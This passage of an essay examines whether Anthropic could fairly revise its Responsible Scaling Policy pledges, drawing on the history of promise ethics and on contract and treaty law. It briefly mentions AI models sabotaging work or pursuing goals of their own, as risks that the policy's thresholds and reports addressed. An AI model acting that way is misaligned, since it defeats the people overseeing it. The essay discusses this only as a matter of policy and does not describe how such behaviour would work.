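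The changelog in the current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions. The table gives the changes that matter most to Anthropic's earlier pledges.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with the "extreme emergency" clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider escape clause; less frequent evaluations; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
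| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; end of the commitment to define each level's tests before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no implied pledge to pause alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not cover |
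| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

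Version 2.2 looks minor, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic explained that the standard was meant for dangers that come mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that a few employees able to steal a model would make little difference to these dangers. That may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has corrected a standard or lowered it to the level it already met.

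### What version 3.0 replaced it with

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that paused alone might only let less careful ones take the lead.

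Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

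Williams and Freund also report an argument about incentives. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards or to stop. Anthropic made that finding itself, so it had a reason to avoid making it. This is a serious defect in any pledge whose trigger the promisor controls, and version 3.0 removes it by reducing what a finding obliges Anthropic to do. Having an independent assessor make the finding would also have remedied the defect, while leaving the pledge in place.

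Version 3.0 still contains firm commitments. Anthropic must maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Under an appendix on competitors, it will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them.

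Under the reasoning in *Mattei*, a promise that depends on what Anthropic believes is not illusory, as long as Anthropic must form the belief honestly. But Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could reduce it if others fell short. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. So if the evidence about competitors is unclear, Anthropic can now proceed, where before it had to hold back.

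### After version 3.0

Anthropic described most of the changes in version 3.1 as clarifications. Readers had wondered whether the company now considered itself unable to pause, and it answered that it could always choose to. In the current text it adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which expresses an attitude but does not commit it to pausing.

The research threshold caused more trouble. In version 3.0 it was the point at which a model could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Anthropic later specified that this meant the overall pace of improvement, not the productivity of researchers. Then, in version 3.4, it added that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Each revision may have made the definition more accurate, but the company was also changing the threshold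 as it got closer to reaching it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the finding on what it expected from future models, not on any model it already had. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to more work on security, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review of the risk reports, but it does not require a pause. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold would have called for safeguards that Anthropic now doubts any company could achieve alone, and a pause if Anthropic lacked them.

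Anthropic has since held back anyway. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also stopped the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls such steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. He still regards stopping AI development in general as "both infeasible and undesirable". On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not yet added the new restraint to that policy.

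These decisions count against the harshest prediction about version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again slow down at a cost to itself. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit the error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and six weeks may or may not be long enough. But Anthropic held back by choice rather than to keep a promise, and in November 2026 nobody outside the company could have demanded the delay.

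### Did the text permit revision?

Anthropic did reserve the right to revise its policy, and the critics accept this. Thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers and is among the most persistent critics, conceding that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, draws a stronger conclusion. He regarded the original policy as a first attempt and expected a new kind of framework to change almost beyond recognition. He also points out that he had proposed escape clauses in his earlier writing on if-then commitments, such as one letting a company stop complying if a developer outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent about this.

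Karnofsky's record shows what he thought such policies should contain. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic had pledged, because he did not work there in 2023. It also supports a narrower right than the one Anthropic used. Someone who proposes an escape clause for a particular event assumes that the commitment holds unless that event happens, since otherwise the clause would be unnecessary.

Anthropic's own wording raises the same difficulty. It announced version 2.0 of its scaling policy as a more flexible approach that still involved "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the entire policy "a public commitment" to the same effect. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic might revise the tests, the levels and the timetable, but only to serve its pledge to hold back dangerous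 models.

The escape clause supports the same conclusion. If a document contains both a general power to amend and a specific exit for a specific problem, readers will expect the promisor to use the exit when that problem comes up. Contract lawyers similarly give specific terms more weight than general ones. The footnote in version 2.0 dealt with almost exactly the problem Anthropic cited in 2026, a competitor racing ahead with weaker safeguards. Yet in version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore used its general power to abandon a commitment when the escape clause probably did not yet allow it to do so.

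The text allowed Anthropic to change the policy by a set procedure, which Anthropic followed. It is much more doubtful that the text also reserved a right to remove the central pledge because keeping it was about to become burdensome.

### Did Anthropic's conduct invite more reliance than the text supported?

A company can publish a cautious document and still let people believe it has promised more. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

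His best-known written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Someone had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that it was hard to take the complaint seriously, and quoted the central sentence of the 2023 policy. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That explanation fits the complaint's wording. But a reader who asked when the company would pause, and got that answer, would be unlikely to guess that the company might remove the condition before meeting it.

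The most telling evidence comes from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who thinks version 3.0 is better than the old policy and Habryka's example is a poor one. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Thomas accepts that the company's general tone, much of the first version and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He attributes this to "pretty poor judgement", including his own. Karnofsky, too, wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, find that the company gave many people the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

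It is less certain how many people acted on that impression. Critics say that some planned their careers around the policy. Karnofsky thinks this is probably partly true, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and who made important decisions as a result. Thomas concedes that the policy helped recruit people who cared about safety, but believes it mattered less than an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the limits of what AI could do.

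These differences affect how strong each person's complaint is. An engineer who turned down other work because Anthropic would pause is in something like Anna Feinberg's position, and has lost more than someone who read the policy and felt calmer. Another dispute concerns people who argued for voluntary commitments when they might have pressed for laws. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the change, contends that Anthropic used its pledge to make that argument when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas replies that the purpose was to show that such commitments worked, so that legislators could adopt them. California, New York and the European Union later required safety frameworks, which supports Thomas but does not settle what stricter law might have been possible in 2023.

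### Does correcting the impression late cure the wrong?

Williams and Freund consider three things Anthropic could have done in 2026. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little to the danger. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

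This argument is convincing as a comparison between open and secret departure. A company that says in February what it will not do in November gives others time to respond, and thezvi, who believes that Anthropic broke important promises, thanks it for saying so in advance. But the argument assumes that Anthropic would not keep the pledge. If Anthropic would not keep it because the company decided not to, that fact cannot also justify the decision. Alder could not defend its June release by saying that it would never have waited for the tester anyway.

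Under English law, early notice that a promise won't be kept can be useful to the other party and still be a breach. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a man hired a courier for a tour starting on 1 June, then wrote on 11 May that he no longer needed him. The court held that the letter was itself a breach, so the courier could sue at once. The warning was still useful because it left the courier free to look for other work, which reduced his loss. Similarly, Anthropic's openness can be valuable without showing that the company owed nothing.

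If Anthropic did have a right to revise but had led people to believe it would not use that right for this purpose, *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955) fits better. In that case, a patent owner had stopped collecting certain payments from a manufacturer during the Second World War. The House of Lords held that the owner could resume collecting them only after reasonable notice, and could not claim the payments missed in the meantime. By analogy, Anthropic could correct the impression it had given and be bound from then on only by what it now said. The correction would not address what people had already done in reliance on the earlier impression.

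The delay before the correction therefore matters, and it was long. Thomas recalls that many staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the months that followed, and version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to thezvi, the board approved the change only shortly before it took effect, but the company could have told the public that it was reconsidering the pledge before it reached a decision. A person choosing between job offers in the summer of 2025 would have wanted to know. Anthropic announced the change on 24 February 2026 and put it into force the same day.

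Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. On Owens's view of promises, those judgements are consistent. On the evidence, Anthropic had a fair case for changing its policy but little justification for letting people think it would not change it in this way. It lessened the wrong by announcing the change before it reached the threshold. It still has a duty to those who relied on the pledge, which a general explanation of the change does not fully discharge.

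### What makes a reserved right fair

Alder could have kept some freedom without making its pledge meaningless. It might have written: "If the tester is more than thirty days late through no fault of ours, our independent safety director may allow a release without the report, after fourteen days' public notice. We may change this policy in other ways, but no change will apply to a model already in testing." Customers would know what they could count on, and Alder would have the protection it could reasonably want against an unreliable tester.

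A stated trigger limits the promisor to reasons it has disclosed in advance. It cannot cover everything, and Anthropic reasonably says that nobody in 2023 could specify thresholds for models several generations away. A general power to amend is a sensible way to handle what the promisor could not know, but a bad way to handle a problem it foresaw and dealt with in the pledge itself.

**Notice** gives people time to object, or to change plans that depended on the pledge. Halliburton's employees had ten days' notice. Anthropic's current policy falls short because its rule on changes only requires Anthropic to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so Anthropic doesn't have to give any advance notice.

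The pledge should also **name who decides** whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic does this for amendments, which its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose and its board approves. For the thresholds, the company decides. The risk of that became apparent in 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI research was speeding up by less than a factor of two, roughly the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the confidential version and, Zinner reports, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it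 had not. People can disagree honestly about such a close call, but a promisor that makes it alone, about its own obligations, will find it hard to persuade anyone that it didn't choose the answer for convenience.

The most important limit is that **a promisor should not revise a pledge at the moment when keeping it first requires a sacrifice**, because people wanted the pledge for that moment. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same point about being able to rely on a commitment when conditions are unfavourable. If a company keeps its word while that is easy and amends it when that becomes hard, its pledge covers only what it would have done anyway, and the promise is illusory in practice however firm the wording. The limit cannot be absolute, since people often discover that a pledge was a mistake only when they have to act on it. An escape clause is meant for those cases, and other changes can wait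 until the next model.

Anthropic's timing in 2026 was not good, though it could have been worse. It revised its policy more than eight months before it announced that it had met the higher research threshold, and it was open about wanting to change the policy before then. But a lower threshold was already close. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this lower threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised to do while the question remained uncertain. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

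## When do changed circumstances end the obligation?

Even if a company reserved no right to revise its pledge, it can argue that the pledge had unwritten limits. Suppose Norah promises to drive Oscar to the station, and the railway then cancels every train. Oscar no longer needs the lift, so Norah can stay at home. Unlike the parent who misses lunch to collect a child, she breaks no promise, because hers no longer applies.

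Promisors have an obvious interest in claiming that a tacit condition has failed, because the promisee has then lost nothing they had a claim to. If stronger reasons outweigh the promise instead, the promisor may still owe some repair. Some tacit conditions must exist, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But a promisor who can find new ones at will is no more bound than a seller who says he will sell his car unless he changes his mind.

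### From Cicero to Sidgwick

The Roman statesman Cicero argued in *De Officiis* (44 BC) that people should not always keep their promises. One of his examples was a man who leaves his sword with you, goes mad and demands it back. Cicero thought it would be a crime to return it. Although the sword and its owner are the same, you would now be arming a madman, which neither of you had in mind when he left it, and which he would have told you not to do while he was sane.

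In some of Cicero's other examples, the reason for breaking a promise is not a failed condition. A millionaire offers to leave a wise man a fortune if he promises to dance in the forum in broad daylight, and the wise man agrees. Cicero thinks that if the wise man believes such dancing is wrong, he should break the promise and refuse the money. That promise was bad from the start. In another example, a man obtains a remedy for dropsy by agreeing never to use it a second time. Years later the disease returns, and the giver won't consent to another dose. Cicero lets the patient take it because his life is at stake and the giver loses nothing, which is closer to one reason outweighing another.

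About a century later, Seneca drew a general rule from such cases in *On Benefits*. He held that he breaks faith only if everything is as it was when he promised, and that "any change makes me free to reconsider the entire case". Read literally, this would cancel almost every promise, because something always changes, but his examples require a more serious change. He will go out to supper in the cold because he said he would, but not in falling snow. He will get up for a betrothal feast with indigestion, but not with a fever. He also considers how much is at stake. Zeno, the founder of Seneca's Stoic school, promised to lend a man five hundred denarii and did so even after learning that the man was of doubtful character. Seneca thinks Zeno would have refused if the sum had been larger. In practice, then, Seneca asks whether enough has changed to matter, and he lets the promisor decide.

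Aquinas took up Seneca's rule because of a puzzle about honesty. If breaking a promise makes it a lie, and some promises ought to be broken, then some lies seem permissible. Aquinas replied in *Lying* that a person who means to perform is not lying when they promise. If they later fail to perform, they are excused if what they promised was clearly illicit or if the persons and circumstances involved have changed. In the second case they have not been unfaithful either, because they took the appropriate conditions for granted when they promised. His example is St Paul, who promised to return to Corinth but met with obstacles. Aquinas thus treats the condition as part of the promise, because the promisor has it in mind when promising. *Pacta Sunt Servanda* (Wehberg, 1959) traces the legal doctrine of *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, or "clause of things standing thus", to this exception.

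Governments could easily abuse such a clause. In *The Interpretation of Treaties*, a chapter of his 1625 work on war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius denied that every promise depends on circumstances staying the same. He made an exception for promises made only because those circumstances were expected to last. Leo's promise of his model ship to Karen, the collector who gave up collecting, would fit. Grotius also excused a promisor when performance would be unlawful, as with the sword, or "too hard and intolerable". A ruler who has promised troops to an ally may keep them if he needs them all to defend his own country. But Grotius required the clearest evidence for any such exception. Cicero had suggested elsewhere that a promise need not be kept if it would harm the promisee, or harm the promisor more than it would benefit the promisee. Grotius found this too loose. Except in cases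 like the madman's, he would not let promisors judge whether their promise was still useful to the other side, and he did not release them because of a trivial or imaginary loss.

He also saw that the purpose of an agreement can extend an obligation as well as limit it. If a treaty bans warships from a stretch of coast to guard against even a remote danger, it bans harmless warships too. By the same reasoning, Alder could not justify an early release by saying that this model is obviously safe, because people wanted an outside report so they would not have to take Alder's word for that.

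The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, doubted that common sense had a settled view on this question. He wrote that nearly everyone thinks the promisee ought to release the promisor when circumstances change greatly, but that people disagree about whether the promise still binds if the promisee refuses. If there is a general understanding that promises bind only while material circumstances stay the same, he added, it "very much impairs the theoretical definiteness of the duty".

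Sidgwick found the problem harder when the promisee is dead or out of reach and so cannot release the promisor. Most people would then try to do what the promisee would have wanted. But it is hard to infer what someone would have wanted in a very different situation, and honest people will reach different answers. A company that has made a pledge to the public is always in this position. It has to guess what the public would have agreed to, and it has a stake in the answer.

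### Telling a real condition from an invented one

English judges dealt with the same difficulty in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), which Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach* reprints. Taylor and his partner had hired a London music hall for four concerts, at £100 a day. Six days before the first concert, the hall burned down. The contract did not mention fire, and the two men sued the hall's owners for what they had spent on advertising and preparations. Under the older English rule, someone who made an unqualified promise had to perform or pay, because they could have provided for accidents in the contract. Mr Justice Blackburn held that the rule did not apply, because both sides had contracted on the basis that the hall would still be there. People making such contracts, he reasoned, would generally agree to that condition "if it were brought to their minds". The fire therefore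 excused the owners from supplying the hall and Taylor and his partner from paying for it.

Blackburn's test depends on what the parties would have said in a conversation they never had. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon put it more vividly. He imagined an officious bystander interrupting the bargaining to suggest an extra term. A court should read the term into the contract only if both parties would have answered, testily, "Oh, of course!"

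Suppose the bystander had interrupted Alder's launch event to ask whether the pledge would still apply if a court forbade the tester to publish. Alder and its audience would probably have agreed that Alder could not publish what the law prohibited. If he had asked whether the pledge would still apply when a rival was winning customers, Alder's sales director might have said no, but the audience would then have wondered what purpose the pledge served.

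Their reaction suggests a test. **A condition is not tacit if the promisor left it out and stating it would have made people trust the pledge less.** Alder gained trust by making its pledge unconditional, so it cannot later treat the pledge as conditional. It can also ask whether it would accept the same condition in promises others make to it. If the tester had promised Alder a report by May and then took on a better-paying client, Alder would not agree that the promise had lapsed because the market had changed.

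A sceptic may reply that these conversations are fictions. Nobody at Alder thought about fires or court orders, so anyone who says what they "would have" agreed to is making up the answer. In *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966), a US federal appeals court openly said that its task was to "construct a condition of performance", and it set the limit at the point where enforcing a contract becomes commercially senseless. Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, adds that when the parties never discussed an event, we often cannot tell what the promisee assumed about it. He also asks why the promisee's assumption should matter if the promisor's was reasonable.

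A tacit condition takes away something that the words of a public pledge appeared to give. Readers cannot negotiate those words or question the people who drafted them, so a condition that only the promisor would have thought of is unfair to them. Deciding which conditions apply means judging what a reasonable reader would have taken for granted on the day of the pledge, which the promisor's memory cannot settle. This test gives the promisor much less room than asking what would be reasonable now.

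Sometimes nothing has changed except what the promisor knows or believes. Seneca thought only a madman would keep a promise made under a mistake. Sidgwick was stricter. He held that a promisor has pledged to use particular means, not to pursue the promisee's aims in general, so someone who comes to think the means do not serve the end is not ordinarily free to drop them. If Alder discovered that its tester had been inventing results, any reader would accept that fact as a reason not to wait for the report. If it merely came to think that outside tests were less informative than it had hoped, it would have changed its opinion of its own pledge. Real cases can fall between these. For example, Anthropic found that its thresholds were hard to apply, which was one of its reasons for version 3.0 of its policy.

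### Impracticability, frustration and hardship

In 1868 a contractor named Leonard agreed to put up a building in St Paul, Minnesota. It collapsed at three storeys, and again when he retried, because there was quicksand under the site. Wirtz recounts that the state's highest court held him to the contract. If Leonard had wanted protection from quicksand, he should have made a qualified promise.

American courts have since become more lenient. Under section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the defence of **impracticability** has these elements:

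- an event takes place after the parties make the contract;
- they made the contract on the basic assumption that it would not;
- it makes performance impracticable;
- the promisor was not at fault;
- neither the wording nor the circumstances show that the promisor must perform anyway.

"Impracticable" means more than expensive. In *Mineral Park v. Howard* (1916), builders had agreed to take all the gravel for a bridge from one landowner's site. Once they reached the water table, the rest would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount, and the Supreme Court of California excused them from taking it. In the *Transatlantic* case, a ship was carrying wheat from Texas to Iran in 1956 when Egypt closed the Suez Canal. It had to sail around Africa, about 3,000 miles further, at an extra cost of about 14% of the agreed price. The shipowner could not recover the difference, because the longer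 voyage was still within what it had promised.

**Frustration of purpose**, in section 265, applies when a party can still do what it promised, but an event has destroyed its main purpose in making the contract. The usual example is the English case *Krell v Henry* (1903). Henry had rented rooms in Pall Mall to watch Edward VII's coronation procession, which was postponed when the King fell ill. The rooms were still available and Henry could still pay for them, but he did not have to pay the balance because both sides had understood the procession to be the basis of the deal.

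The shared purpose of a safety pledge is to protect the people at risk. Alder may also have hoped that its pledge would attract customers. If customers turn out not to care about outside reports, that hope has failed, but the pledge can still serve the purpose Alder shared with its readers.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, publishes model rules for international contracts that include a defence of **hardship**. As UNIDROIT's *Hardship* sets it out, events must fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, by raising the cost of one side's performance or lowering the value of what it receives. The events must also meet four requirements:

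1. They happen, or the disadvantaged party learns of them, after the contract is made.
2. That party could not reasonably have taken them into account at the time.
3. They are beyond its control.
4. It did not assume the risk of them.

UNIDROIT's illustrations show how strict the hardship test is. A carrier whose fuel costs have risen cannot demand a five per cent price increase. A company that agreed to supply oil at a fixed price for five years, despite acute tensions in the region, cannot plead hardship when war breaks out nearby. An insurer that covers shipping against war must pay even if war and civil insurrection break out in three countries at once, because it sold protection against that risk. But a waste company may plead hardship if the government sets storage prices ten times higher halfway through a four-year contract.

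UNIDROIT allows cost alone to count as hardship, but proving hardship gives the promisor only a right to request renegotiation. The promisor must make the request promptly and give its grounds. The request does not by itself entitle the promisor to stop performing, because, UNIDROIT explains, the remedy is exceptional and people might abuse it. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract, adjust it or leave it as it stands.

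### Article 62 and the Danube dams

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains international law's version of the doctrine. A state may not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee unless the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Even then, the state may not rely on the change if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the change results from the state's own breach.

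Despite their different origins, the three sets of rules have much in common.

| Common element | *Restatement*, sections 261 and 265 | UNIDROIT on hardship | Article 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic assumption failed | The parties assumed that the event would not happen | Events upset the basic balance of the contract | The old circumstances were an essential basis of consent |
| The change was not foreseen | Not a separate element, but a foreseeable event is harder to excuse | The party could not reasonably have taken it into account | The parties did not foresee it |
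| The promisor neither caused the change nor took the risk | No fault, and nothing shows that the promisor must perform anyway | Beyond the party's control, and a risk it did not assume | Not the result of the state's own breach |
| Performance became radically different, not merely dearer | Performance is impracticable, or its main purpose has gone | Cost or value has changed so much that the balance is fundamentally different | The remaining obligations are radically transformed |

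The International Court of Justice applied Article 62 in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, had agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungarians came to fear environmental damage, and in 1989 their government stopped work on its dam at Nagymaros. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty. Circumstances had changed greatly by then, since communist rule had ended in both countries and Czechoslovakia was about to divide.

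Hungary argued that the treaty had served a "socialist integration" that no longer existed, that both countries had moved to a market economy, that the project had become less profitable, and that environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The Court rejected each of these arguments. The political conditions and economic system of 1977 had been relevant, but the treaty was about producing energy, controlling floods and improving navigation, and those aims did not depend on either. The project might have looked less profitable in 1992, but not by enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. Advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had articles that let the parties take them into account as the project went on.

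Hungary also pleaded that performance had become impossible. The Court replied that if the two states could no longer run the project jointly, this was mainly because Hungary had not done its share of the work. It also rejected a separate plea of necessity. Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully, by diverting the river on its own, but the treaty still remained in force. The Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate.

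The judgment distinguishes the circumstances in which parties make a commitment from those the commitment depends on. A company might make a safety pledge while governments are pressing for one and investors are patient. If the governments then lose interest and the investors become restless, the company's circumstances have changed greatly, but testing a dangerous model is as valuable as before. The judgment also counts against a promisor that gave itself a way to adapt the commitment, did not use it, and then argued that the commitment was too rigid.

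Some states would prefer a looser rule. *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019) finds signs in recent practice of an older version of the doctrine, popular among scholars in the early twentieth century, that lets a state abandon a treaty that conflicts with its vital interests. Under that version, the obligation depends on the promisor's own needs, which the promisor usually defines, rather than on a shared assumption. Grotius's objection to Cicero applies in full to this version.

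### The French nuclear tests

A company's safety pledge is one-sided, unlike a contract or treaty, which gives something to each party. Its nearest legal parallel is a public declaration by a state.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that the atmospheric tests planned for that summer would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974) the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had bound France, which left no dispute to decide. A state that makes a public undertaking and intends to be bound by it is bound, even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. Other states may rely on the undertaking and are entitled to insist that the state respect it.

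The French statements did not mention revocation, but the Court added that France had not made them in reliance on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". It read the undertaking narrowly in other respects. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case failed because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

Critics have questioned whether France intended to bind itself in law. The Court inferred that intention from what French leaders had said and the circumstances in which they said it, much as a reasonable reader has to infer a company's intention. A chamber of the Court was more cautious in *Frontier Dispute* (1986), where Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's findings on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. The chamber held that this did not bind Mali, because the two neighbours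 could have signed an agreement. France had no such alternative because it was addressing the whole world. Alder has no such alternative either, because it cannot sign a contract with everyone its model may affect. The lack of a signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that Alder did not mean to commit itself.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew these cases together in ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. Only a declaration in clear and specific terms creates an obligation, and any doubt about its scope favours the narrower reading. Under Principle 10, a state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, one considers:

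- any specific terms of the declaration that deal with revocation;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far there has been a fundamental change in the circumstances.

Principle 10 is more flexible than Article 62. A state must meet every requirement of Article 62 to leave a treaty under it, while Principle 10 lists factors to weigh. A large change might justify revoking a declaration that few people rely on, while a smaller one would not if others had given up alternatives because of the declaration. A stated right to revise also counts, as it did for Anthropic. This flexibility suits one-sided pledges, since it would be harsh to hold someone who received nothing in return more tightly than a party to a bargain. Companies, though, usually make pledges to gain trust, staff or freedom from regulation, and a company that has already had these benefits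 has a weaker claim to leniency.

### A fire and a price war

Suppose that on 10 May a fire destroys the laboratory of Alder's tester. Alder and its readers had both assumed that there would be a working tester. Fires are foreseeable in the sense that everyone knows they happen, but no sensible reader would have expected the pledge to mention them. Alder did not start this one, and nothing in its pledge suggests that it took the risk. (It would be less sympathetic if it had picked the laboratory for its low price after a failed safety inspection.)

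It is less clear that performance has become radically different. The owners in *Taylor v. Caldwell* could not supply a hall that no longer existed, but Alder can still keep its pledge by holding the model back. If another tester could finish by September, Alder's wait would be longer and more expensive, but still the kind it promised. In law, such an obstacle is called temporary impracticability. It would at most suspend Alder's duty to produce the report, and would not permit Alder to release the model without one.

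Suppose that no other laboratory in the world can do the work and that rebuilding this one will take five years. To keep its pledge to the letter, Alder would have to release nothing until then. It promised to have its models tested, not to leave the business, so the fire has ended the obligation in its original form. But Alder should still ask Sidgwick's question about what the promisees would have wanted, and they would almost certainly have wanted some outside testing. If two less specialised testers could examine most of what matters, Alder should use them and say publicly what they could not cover.

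In the other version the laboratory is unharmed. The tester needs until 15 July, as before, but in May a rival cuts its prices by half and announces a new model for June. Alder did not cause the price war, but nothing else counts in its favour. It may have assumed that its customers would wait, but readers of the pledge had no reason to share that assumption. Competition was foreseeable, because Alder had competitors when it made the pledge. Alder had also accepted the risk. Anyone who promises to wait for a report agrees to bear the cost of waiting, and for a company selling AI models much of that cost is business lost to rivals. Alder is like the insurer that sold cover against war and then found the wars too expensive. The price war has not changed what Alder has to do, which is to wait for the tester as it promised.

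Alder might answer that this price war is so severe that a six-week delay would bankrupt it. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a rise in cost can amount to hardship if it is large enough, but not if the party could reasonably have taken it into account or had assumed the risk. Even a party with a good claim has to raise it promptly, explain it, and normally keep performing while the other side considers it. Alder cannot renegotiate with the public, but it could announce in May that the pledge threatens its survival, publish the figures, ask for objections, and hold the model back while people respond. If it first mentions hardship on the morning of the release, it will have decided alone that its obligation is over, before anyone else could test the claim.

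## Does a rival's conduct free the promisor?

A price war does not excuse Alder's June release, because Alder accepted the risk of competition. But Alder's managers may also think it unfair to be held to rules that a rival ignores. Suppose that the rival, Birch, never waits for outside testers and has just released a powerful model without any report. Alder's chief executive tells reporters that nobody can expect Alder to keep rules that Birch doesn't. Many people would sympathise, as they would with someone who stops washing up for a flatmate who never does it, but the cases differ because Alder had no arrangement with Birch of the kind the flatmates had with each other.

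### Exchanged promises and one-sided pledges

When two parties exchange promises, each normally performs in return for the other's performance. In *Kingston v Preston* (1773), the silk merchant Preston had agreed to hand over his business to Kingston, who had agreed to provide security for the price. Kingston provided none and sued for the business anyway. Lord Mansfield ruled against him because the security was meant to spare Preston from relying on Kingston's word.

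Modern courts accept this defence of non-performance only if the other side's failure is serious, or "material" in the wording of section 237 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had fitted a country house with pipes of equal quality but a different make from the one specified in the contract. New York's highest court held that the owner still had to pay the balance of the price.

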